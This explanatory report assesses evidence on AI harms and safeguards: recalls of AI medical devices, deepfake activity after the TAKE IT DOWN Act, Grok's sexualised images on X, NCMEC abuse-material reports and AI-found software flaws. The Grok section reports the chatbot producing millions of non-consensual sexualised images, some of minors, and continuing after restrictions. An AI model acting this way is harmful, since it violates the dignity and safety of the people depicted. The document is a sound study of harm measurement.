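| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None took place | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Combining the last two rows gives an odds ratio of 3.1, close to the one Lee and colleagues found. But the association was much weaker when Ren and colleagues fitted a model that accounts for many other characteristics. For devices with missing study information, the hazard ratio for recall was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The estimate for devices explicitly reported as having no study was slightly closer to 1, which is a little surprising if skipping the study leads to recalls.

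### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

A simple recall percentage doesn't account for how long each device has been on sale. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (2026) reports that companies recalled 11.4% of other 510(k) devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. The rate for AI devices is lower, at 6.3%, but they are newer on average and have had less time to be recalled, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they are safer. Having many newer devices also inflates the share of recalls that happen early, because a device that has been on sale for only a year can't yet have been recalled in its third.

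Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, corrects for this. Each device counts as at risk from clearance until its first recall or the end of the data. A device not recalled by the end of the data is "censored", meaning we know only that it went at least that long without a recall.

Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices were free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the following two. So recalls cluster soon after clearance, even after accounting for the devices' age.

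In survival analysis, "hazard" does not mean the potential to cause harm. It is the rate at which devices that have so far escaped a recall have their first one. Ren and colleagues' model has this form:

recall hazard = baseline hazard at that age × hazard ratio for each characteristic

A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that devices with missing study information have a recall rate 39% higher than otherwise similar devices of the same age with a study. In the model, a typical device with a study and no reported safety problems has a 3.7% chance of recall in its first year. Multiplying its hazard by 1.39 raises that to 5.1%. Across the credible interval, the chance would range from 3.1% to 12.4%.

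If the model is right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and values below 1, which would mean that devices with missing information had fewer recalls. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as increased because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For the whole interval to lie above 1, that probability would have had to be at least 97.5%.

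The result doesn't show that testing is useless either. With only 13 recalls in each of the two groups, even a large effect would be hard to estimate precisely. The model also adjusts for problems reported after release, such as wrong outputs. Poor testing may lead to recalls through these problems, so adjusting for them may remove some of the effect of testing from the estimate.

### Which devices get a study

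The higher figure from Lee and colleagues may be too high, because devices with a study differ from the rest in other ways. This selection effect can make testing look better or worse than it is.

Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 medical devices of all kinds that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Devices with premarket approval, which requires a trial, had 2.74 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, and for the most serious type of recall the hazard was 7.3 times as high. The FDA requires trials for pacemakers and other products that can kill when they fail, and it also monitors them more closely after approval, so the trials themselves probably did not make these devices dangerous.

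Among AI devices, selection may work in the opposite direction. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware can overheat, break or lose power, and a clinical study of the algorithm would do little to prevent this. If 15% of devices with a reported study included hardware, compared with 41% of the others, their recall rates would be about 3.6% and 6.2% even if studies had no effect. That difference would account for roughly half of the gap in the raw data.

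The results of Ren and colleagues and Lee and colleagues may differ partly because only Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware. Both studies adjusted for medical specialty, which also matters. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 0.3% of radiology devices to a registered trial, compared with 9.5% of cardiovascular devices. Dubin and colleagues found that radiology devices of all kinds had an unusually high recall rate.

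Neither study of AI devices adjusted for intended function or risk class. A program that measures the size of an organ and one that looks for strokes may both belong to radiology, but they differ in how much they are tested and in what happens when they fail. A company that pays for an optional study may also write its software more carefully, which could prevent recalls even if the study found no problems.

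### A recall is not an injury

The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as the correction or removal of a product that breaks the law, usually because it is defective or a risk to health. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves. A recall may mean taking a device away, adjusting a setting or printing a new label. The FDA grades each recall by risk, from class I for a reasonable chance of serious harm or death to class III for problems unlikely to injure anyone. Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with class III the highest risk.

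Whether a device was recalled therefore doesn't reliably show whether it injured anyone. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilisation implant that its maker withdrew after safety concerns without a formal recall. They also argue that a metal hip implant under a class II recall did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler under a class I recall.

Recalls also prevent harm. If a new standard made companies monitor their products more closely, they might find more faults, recall more devices and injure fewer patients. Anyone who measured harm by counting recalls would conclude that the standard had failed. Recall data may also miss dangerous errors that companies fix in routine software updates, and Lee and colleagues excluded updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

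The number of recalled devices is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues did, with only 47 more devices on their list and about three more months of data. Most of the difference is probably due to how the two teams matched recalls to devices.

### The missing number of patients

Neither study had data on how many patients each device had served. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which appears once in 50,000 uses. The chance that anyone has seen it is 2% after 1,000 uses and 86% after 100,000. The more widely used device is therefore much more likely to be recalled, although both are equally dangerous to each patient.

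Differences in how widely devices are used could explain some of Lee and colleagues' results. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of recall events and nearly 99% of recalled units. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but listed companies may also sell more of each product. Recalls of devices without validation covered 12,193 units on average, compared with 6,523 for other devices. A few very large recalls dominate these averages, but if devices without validation were in wider use, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of validation.

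Adverse-event reports are closer to actual harm, but they have the same problem. The FDA collects them in its MAUDE database, and its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the data to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and the reports don't show how often people use each device.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a group of 823 AI devices. A blood glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes accounted for 63% of them, possibly because their makers were unusually diligent about reporting. The database listed two deaths, and in both cases the report indicated that the device was not to blame.

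TruDi, a surgical navigation system, had eight reported malfunctions in its first three years, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after its maker added AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. Such figures are easy to misinterpret. The AI may have made surgery more dangerous, as two patients allege in lawsuits, but surgeons may also have used the system more often or reported problems more readily. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the investigation behind the figures, notes that the FDA's reports are not meant to establish causes. The current owner denies that there is credible evidence against the system.

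### A study that could measure the effect of testing

The best opportunity to measure whether the rules reduce harm would come from changing them for some types of device but not others. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied past cases in which the FDA moved established device types to a lower class with lighter requirements. He linked FDA records to health insurance claims and compared these types with others that stayed in their original class. Severe adverse events did not increase after the change, and for mature technologies they fell. Rogers suggests that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits can partly replace review before release.

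These findings concern medical devices in general, and the safety results are less certain than they sound. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* describes how moving devices from class III to class II affected adverse events, and calls the effects mixed in direction and somewhat noisy. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), which covers an earlier version of the work, reports that device-related hospitalisations rose after such moves, while deaths did not. Hospitalisations may have risen because more patients were using the devices.

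The FDA could require a prospective study for some types of AI device from a fixed date. Researchers would then compare the change in injuries and wrong diagnoses per use for those types with the change for types the rule didn't cover. They would need several years of data from before the FDA proposed the rule, because companies might rush to get clearance before it took effect. They would also have to watch for companies that redescribe a product to avoid the requirement. If the rule kept some devices off the market, its effect would include both the injuries those devices would have caused and the illnesses they would have caught.

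MAUDE records each device's clearance number, so researchers could link injury reports to individual products. To turn the reports into rates, they would also need data from hospitals or insurers on how often each device is used, measured in patients, scans or alerts. Hospital records would also reveal errors that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues describe a program that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, but together they greatly overstate how many patients are ill.

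Recalls would be too rare to serve as this study's only outcome measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in first-year recalls from 3.4% to 1.7% of devices, researchers would need about 1,340 devices with the requirement and as many without it. The FDA had authorised only 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. Measuring errors per patient would give far more statistical power, because one widely used device can produce thousands of results a day.

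In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which could lead to rules that require less testing. Closer monitoring would itself raise the number of recorded problems, so to measure the effect of lighter testing, researchers would need the monitoring to start a year or two earlier.

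## Sexual deepfakes: a new law, a closed website and displaced activity

Sexual deepfakes are realistic sexual images or videos of real people made with AI, usually without their consent. They are one of the few AI harms for which researchers have estimated what would have happened without a particular measure. In spring 2025 the US Congress passed a law against such images, and one of the best-known websites for them closed. Activity on three other sites then rose above the researchers' estimate. Some of that activity was probably displaced from the closed site, but the increase seems too large for displacement alone to explain.

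### The law and the closure

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, after the Senate had approved it, and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. A week later the website MrDeepfakes shut down, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the provider left because of the law. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

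Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains its two main parts. The Act immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to take images down within 48 hours of a valid request. Data from 2025 can therefore show how people responded to the criminal penalties and to the prospect of removals, but not whether the removal duty works.

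### How synthetic control works

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites that remained open. These were the anonymous message board 4chan and two pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Deepfake posts on these sites might have increased even without the law and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how the deepfake sections would have developed in that case by using each site's sections for other kinds of pornography. Those sections share the site's design and general popularity, but the law and the closure should have affected them much less. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the seat belt studies, requires a comparison group that would have followed a parallel trend. Synthetic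 control instead constructs a comparison group as a weighted average of several candidates.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Software picks the ones that best reproduce the deepfake section's weekly posts before the event, as in this invented example:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 | Weighted average | Deepfake section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 90 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
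| Week 3 | 100 | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Week 4, after the event | 110 | 170 | 130 | 150 |

Weights of two-thirds and one-third reproduce the first three weeks exactly. The same weights predict 130 posts in week 4, but the deepfake section received 150, so the estimated effect is 20 posts. In general:

gap = actual posts − (weight 1 × posts in section 1 + weight 2 × posts in section 2 + …)

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro averaged this gap over the 23 weeks after the House vote.

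A gap of 20 means little if the method often produces gaps that large where nothing happened. They therefore ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each comparison section as if the law had targeted it. For every section, they divided the mean squared gap after the vote by the mean squared gap before it. A high ratio means that the section followed its weighted average closely before the vote and departed from it afterwards. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank by this ratio, counting from the highest, divided by the number of sections. Ranking first out of 27 gives a p-value of 1 ÷ 27, or 0.037, which is the lowest possible with 27 sections.

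### More posts than expected

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
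| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. Over the whole study period, the deepfake section of Website A received roughly 1,500 posts a week, the AI section of Website B 900 and 4chan's request board 10,000. The gaps are therefore about half of normal traffic on Website A, a ninth on Website B and a third on 4chan.

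The test behind the largest gap is the weakest because only nine comparison boards on 4chan were suitable. With so few boards, the request board's p-value is 0.100 even though it ranked first. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark this result as significant because it is the lowest value possible, but the request board would have had about a one in ten chance of ranking first even if nothing had happened.

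The posts also differ as evidence of harm. On 4chan, people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened a thread and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label covers any pornography made with AI, which may include images of people who do not exist. Users choose their own labels, so some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" without changing what they post.

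### Two events at once, and a third in March

The estimates combine the effects of the law, which should have deterred people from posting on the remaining sites, and the closure of MrDeepfakes, which should have sent those sites new users. For example, if the law had cut posting on Website A by 20% and arrivals from MrDeepfakes had then raised it by 80%, the data would show only a 44% increase, even though the law had reduced posting. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that they cannot separate the two effects.

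On Website A, activity began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Many websites had until 16 March to complete a risk assessment for illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio behind the placebo test rose from 79 to 635. This was because the "before" period no longer included the weeks when activity was already diverging, so the estimate fitted that period much better. The website closure in May came too late to have started the rise. Users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

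The timing makes changes on the other sites hard to interpret too. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so in the first weeks after the vote the site was also recovering from the outage. On Website B, AI-generated posts dipped until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is rather late for a response to events in late April and early May.

The Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes may also have affected the comparison sections. The Act covers real intimate images as well as deepfakes, and if it made people wary of posting leaked photographs in those sections, the weighted average would fall and the deepfake section's growth would be overstated. If former MrDeepfakes users also posted in the comparison sections, that growth would be understated.

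Better software is probably a bigger problem. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they cannot show how much the deepfake sections would have grown from better AI tools alone. The weights account for that growth only if it continued as it had over the previous six months. A new tool that turned a single photograph into a convincing video could have produced the same results even without the law or the website's closure.

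### When a local success is a global zero

Researchers have to subtract displaced activity from the reduction at the target. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and its users make the same 1,000 posts on other sites, the closure has prevented nothing. If instead 400 of the posts move to three other sites and 600 are never made, anyone who monitors only those three sites will see an increase and conclude that the closure backfired, although it prevented 60% of the posts.

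Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro monitored three receiving sites and did not measure the total across all sites, so their results do not rule out the second case. They do allow a rough check on how much of the increase could have come from MrDeepfakes. That site received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or 134 a week. Even if it was three times as busy by 2025, moving every post to Website A would explain only about half of the extra 737 posts a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, while MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its entire history. Some of the new contributors may previously have only watched, and one person can count more than once, but displacement alone is still unlikely to account for the rise. Other possible causes are better tools, publicity about the law and the closure, or the general growth of the activity.

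Activity has also moved elsewhere after earlier bans and closures. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. That year, two large sites for sex advertisements closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found no apparent effect on violence against women or prostitution arrests. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on offshore sites.

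Displacement can also change who gets hurt. MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets, but 4chan has no such rule. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted on 4chan's request board over 41 days in early 2026 and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The paper describes a shift towards private individuals, but part of the difference must come from studying a site with different rules, and the software used to recognise celebrities was right only 88% of the time. If activity did move from MrDeepfakes to 4chan, the same number of images could harm more private people, who often have less help in dealing with it. However, 4chan posts disappear within days, so fewer people may see each image.

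### Twenty-two rules and one lasting shift

Abraham and colleagues, who compared news reports with official records on driverless cars, also looked for the effects of rules on deepfakes of all kinds, using 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. After adjusting the monthly counts for Google searches and the availability of deepfake software, they found one lasting upward shift, in March 2022. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

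The researchers then compared the three months before each of 22 laws, company policies and international agreements with the three months after. Few were followed by a significant change. Of the six with tabulated results, only TikTok's August 2020 policy update was followed by a significant fall. A significant rise followed the launch of Facebook's contest to build deepfake detectors. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules can work when a platform enforces them, but that broad international frameworks cannot reach anonymous users.

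The TikTok result is poor evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so a three-month window would typically contain one incident or none. There was also no comparison group. An international declaration would hardly change people's behaviour within three months, even if it later led to effective laws. The list of events ends in February 2025, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

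The measure of exposure is also weak. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars, or user bookmarks, of eight deepfake projects on the software-sharing site GitHub and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars do not measure how often people use a program, and they do not cover commercial "nudify" websites or chatbots at all. In a finer breakdown of the data, February to September 2025 has the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk is close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk really fell.

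Even the date of the shift is uncertain. It falls in February 2022 or September 2021 under other versions of the exposure measure. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but in their own list of software they write that Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023.

### The removal duty

Since the platforms' duty began, most of the public evidence has concerned enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that fail to act. It also sent warning letters to 12 websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. The FTC letter mentions civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked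 the public to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit.

A good test of whether the duty reduces harm would compare how long images stayed online before and after it began, and check whether the same images reappeared on other sites. The number of complaints will not show whether harm has fallen. The complaint site did not exist before May 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and complaints will probably rise as more people hear of the site.

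The duty may have little effect on the sites in the 2025 study. Website A has no formal removal process, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan explains how to request a removal, but a post may disappear before anyone handles the request. It is still worth measuring the board again, because Cui and colleagues finished collecting their data in March 2026, which gives a baseline from before the duty. They found about 13,700 posts a week and the earlier study found roughly 10,000, but the two teams collected threads differently, so the difference isn't good evidence of growth.

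The tools for making deepfakes are as hard to remove as the images. Cui and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the videos in their collection to Wan, an AI model that anyone can download and run without a safety filter. Users also share modified models through an archive. Hosting sites had deleted 63% of these models at least once, but people could still download them from the archive. A hosting site could therefore report thousands of deletions while the supply stayed much the same.

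### The restrictions on Grok

A company can change its own product more easily than anyone can recall downloaded software. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that edits photographs on request and posts the results publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

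Estimates of how many were sexualised vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues put the number at 1.8 million or more, at least 41% of the total, counting only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children, and its definition included swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 in the same sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate takes into account whether the people shown had consented.

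These images add very little to a count of incidents, because OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers around 3 million of them in one entry.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European non-profit, found people in minimal attire in 53% of Grok's images on X between 25 December and 1 January. AI Forensics later reported that this share had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images also fell significantly after the first restriction, so the number of sexualised images on X must have fallen even more steeply than their share.

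X's restrictions probably caused much of the drop, because it happened so quickly, though a viral craze would have faded somewhat anyway. It is less clear why X acted, since governments in several countries had opened investigations and the public outcry was intense. The figures cover only Grok's public account. The restrictions did not initially apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make more explicit images in private. Euronews (2026) reported in late January that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content in one analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. In February, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people who had not consented.

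Without usage figures for the app and website, nobody outside the company can tell how many requests moved there. Even a complete move might have reduced harm. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts calling on Grok were replies to other people's posts, so many women would have seen the altered pictures under their own photographs. Pictures made privately in the app or on the website would not humiliate their subjects in public unless the people who made them shared them.

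A later restriction offers a better comparison. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported in October 2026 that users in Britain could no longer view, generate or share pornographic content on the standalone Grok service. If the company released monthly figures by country, researchers could use other countries as a comparison group, as long as they accounted for British users who disguise their location.

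In October Ofcom, the British regulator, had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### A flood of reports from one company

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division.

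Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* examines the first half of 2025, when Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known abuse images, and by its account none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Many did not concern abuse images, because the company had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for anything from abusive images made with AI to old photographs in training data. News coverage then described the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse.

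The scanning accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in reports between 2024 and 2025, even though it was a safety measure intended to keep abuse images out of AI models.

Reports from everyone else still rose. Without Amazon, NCMEC's categories for 2025 add up to about 330,000. The comparable figure for 2024 is at most 67,000, so the number grew about fivefold or more. But most of these reports do not describe newly generated images either:

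| AI-related reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt recorded | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data | 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
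| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

A rise in reports may mean that more people are misusing AI tools, or that more companies are checking what their users upload. An attempt that a filter blocks can also generate a report, so a stricter safeguard could increase the number of reports while reducing the number of images.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse material, provides stronger evidence of real growth. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) cites the foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The foundation's analysts assess the material themselves, so the rise does not depend on how companies fill in a form. They may have searched harder in 2025, but that alone could hardly explain a 265-fold increase.

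NCMEC's count of victims is closer to realised harm than any of the report totals. Over 2024 and 2025, it includes more than 275 identified children who were directly victimised with AI-generated abuse material, often by people they knew. This is a minimum because it excludes unidentified children.

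## Software security: AI-found flaws, attacks and defences

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, steal data or take control. AI has made these flaws much easier to find, both for attackers and the people who maintain the software. The number of flaws made public each month doubled between January and August 2026, and attackers used more of them than in 2025. Several safeguards may have limited the damage, but the available evidence mostly concerns flaws, updates and insurance claims, and is of little help in estimating how much harm any safeguard prevented.

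Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows the steepest increases. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports its monthly totals as 5,045 disclosed flaws in January, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

The security firm VulnCheck reports less alarming figures. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws.

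### Why the two counts differ

Google's count is much narrower. It covers only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, and found 127 in 2025 and 141 from January to August 2026 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). VulnCheck counts a flaw when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is, and 148 of its 495 had been public for more than a year. A third of the 495 are in content management systems, mostly in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck's data stop in June, so they miss August, when Google recorded 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average for the year.

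A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch, or corrective update, is publicly available. Google's zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. The other exploited flaws therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for most of the growth. VulnCheck's data show something similar when split by the time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation:

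| First known exploitation | 2025, flaws per month | First half of 2026, flaws per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 21.3 | 19.3 | −9% |
| 1–31 days after | 6.7 | 12.5 | +88% |
| 32–365 days after | 19.0 | 26.0 | +37% |
| More than a year after | 26.7 | 24.7 | −8% |
| All | 73.7 | 82.5 | +12% |

VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady, which is roughly true of the first two rows combined, but attacks in the month after publication nearly doubled. The two sources therefore agree more closely than their headlines suggest.

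Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare programs before and after a patch and so identify the flaw it corrects. In one case, an AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. This timing does not establish that the attackers used AI. Exploitation was also rising before the strongest models appeared. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm with its own definitions, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

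VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the median would also fall if their speed stayed the same and they had more new flaws to choose from. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) identifies two other problems with such figures. Catalogues of exploited flaws are recent, so many old flaws were added late, which makes past attackers look slower than they were. The figures also leave out every flaw that nobody exploited, so they don't show how likely a flaw is to be attacked.

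### A stable share can hide more attacks

Attackers exploit only about 1.3% of AI-found flaws, but the number they exploit can still grow because AI increases the number of flaws found. If attackers eventually exploited 1.4% of each month's disclosures, that would be 71 of January's 5,045 flaws and 150 of August's 10,740. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, but the number exploited still rose in 2026 because disclosures grew faster than the share fell.

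A falling share doesn't show that defences are working either. If AI uncovers thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker would have noticed, the share drops even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Security researcher Eric Rescorla raised a related problem in 2004, and *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) returns to it. Finding and fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have used that flaw. If a program has many flaws, fixing one may leave attackers with plenty of others.

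The comparison between 1.3% and 1.4% has weaknesses. VulnCheck's overall share divides all flaws first exploited in the half-year, including very old ones, by the roughly 35,000 disclosed in the same months. Only about 190 flaws, or 0.5% of that total, had been exploited within a month of publication. Most of the AI-found flaws are probably recent and have had little time to attract attackers, so a similar rate may mean they are at greater risk than other flaws of the same age. But only 14 of them were exploited, so their true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

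AI-found flaws are also more serious on average. Google found that 50% of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google says much of the difference arises because researchers tend to aim their AI agents at critical software.

### From flaws to victims and losses

An exploited flaw may have one victim or thousands. For attacks that use software flaws, the losses are:

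losses = exploited flaws × victims per exploited flaw × mean loss per victim

Google and VulnCheck measure only the first term. Many other attacks begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee and need no software flaw, but the same loss statistics include their costs.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, according to techUK's *NCSC publishes Annual Review 2024* (2024). It recorded 204 the following year, according to CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025).

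Insurance Times' *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year* reports that British claims fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2024, though they remained about a third above the level of the three preceding years. But over roughly the same period, the NCSC's count of the most severe incidents tripled to 12. These trends can both be real, because a dozen severe incidents barely affect the number of claims, and insured firms are unusual in that most insurers require basic security controls before they offer cover or lower their prices.

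Insurance claims have some advantages as a measure of harm, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold, which provides a denominator, and has a financial reason to check that a loss occurred. But claims leave out uninsured losses, and a few huge events can dominate the total. The retailer Marks & Spencer expected a cyberattack in 2025 to cost it £300 million in gross profit, of which insurance would cover just over £100 million, according to Assured (2025). A change of that size in one year's losses is very weak evidence of whether a national standard worked.

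These loss figures all predate the surge in disclosures in 2026, and annual totals for 2026 will not be complete until next year.

### Which safeguards are standards?

Some of the measures that could limit losses are safety standards, while others are precautions that people may take without one.

| Measure | Type | What it could reduce | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to the strongest models | Standard: a developer's deployment rule | Attackers' ability to find and use flaws | Attacks before and after models of similar ability become widely available |
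| Coordinated disclosure | Standard, if a policy binds the finder | Attacks before a patch exists | Similar flaws published after delays of different lengths, chosen at random |
| Compulsory patch deadlines | Standard: a government directive | Victims per exploited flaw | Break-ins at organisations with and without deadlines, before and after the rule |
| Faster voluntary patching | Adaptation | Victims per exploited flaw | Similar organisations that patch at different speeds, none of them under a deadline |
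| Backups and refusal to pay ransoms | Adaptation, unless a law or contract requires it | Loss per victim | Victims of similar attacks with and without backups |

The two types can be hard to tell apart. A government list of dangerous flaws may prompt private firms to patch faster, even though its deadlines don't bind them. That extra speed is partly an effect of the standard, so an evaluator should count it rather than adjust for it. Backups create a different problem, because they can cut losses even as break-ins rise. An evaluator studying losses would then credit a patch deadline with savings that came from the backups.

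### Project Glasswing

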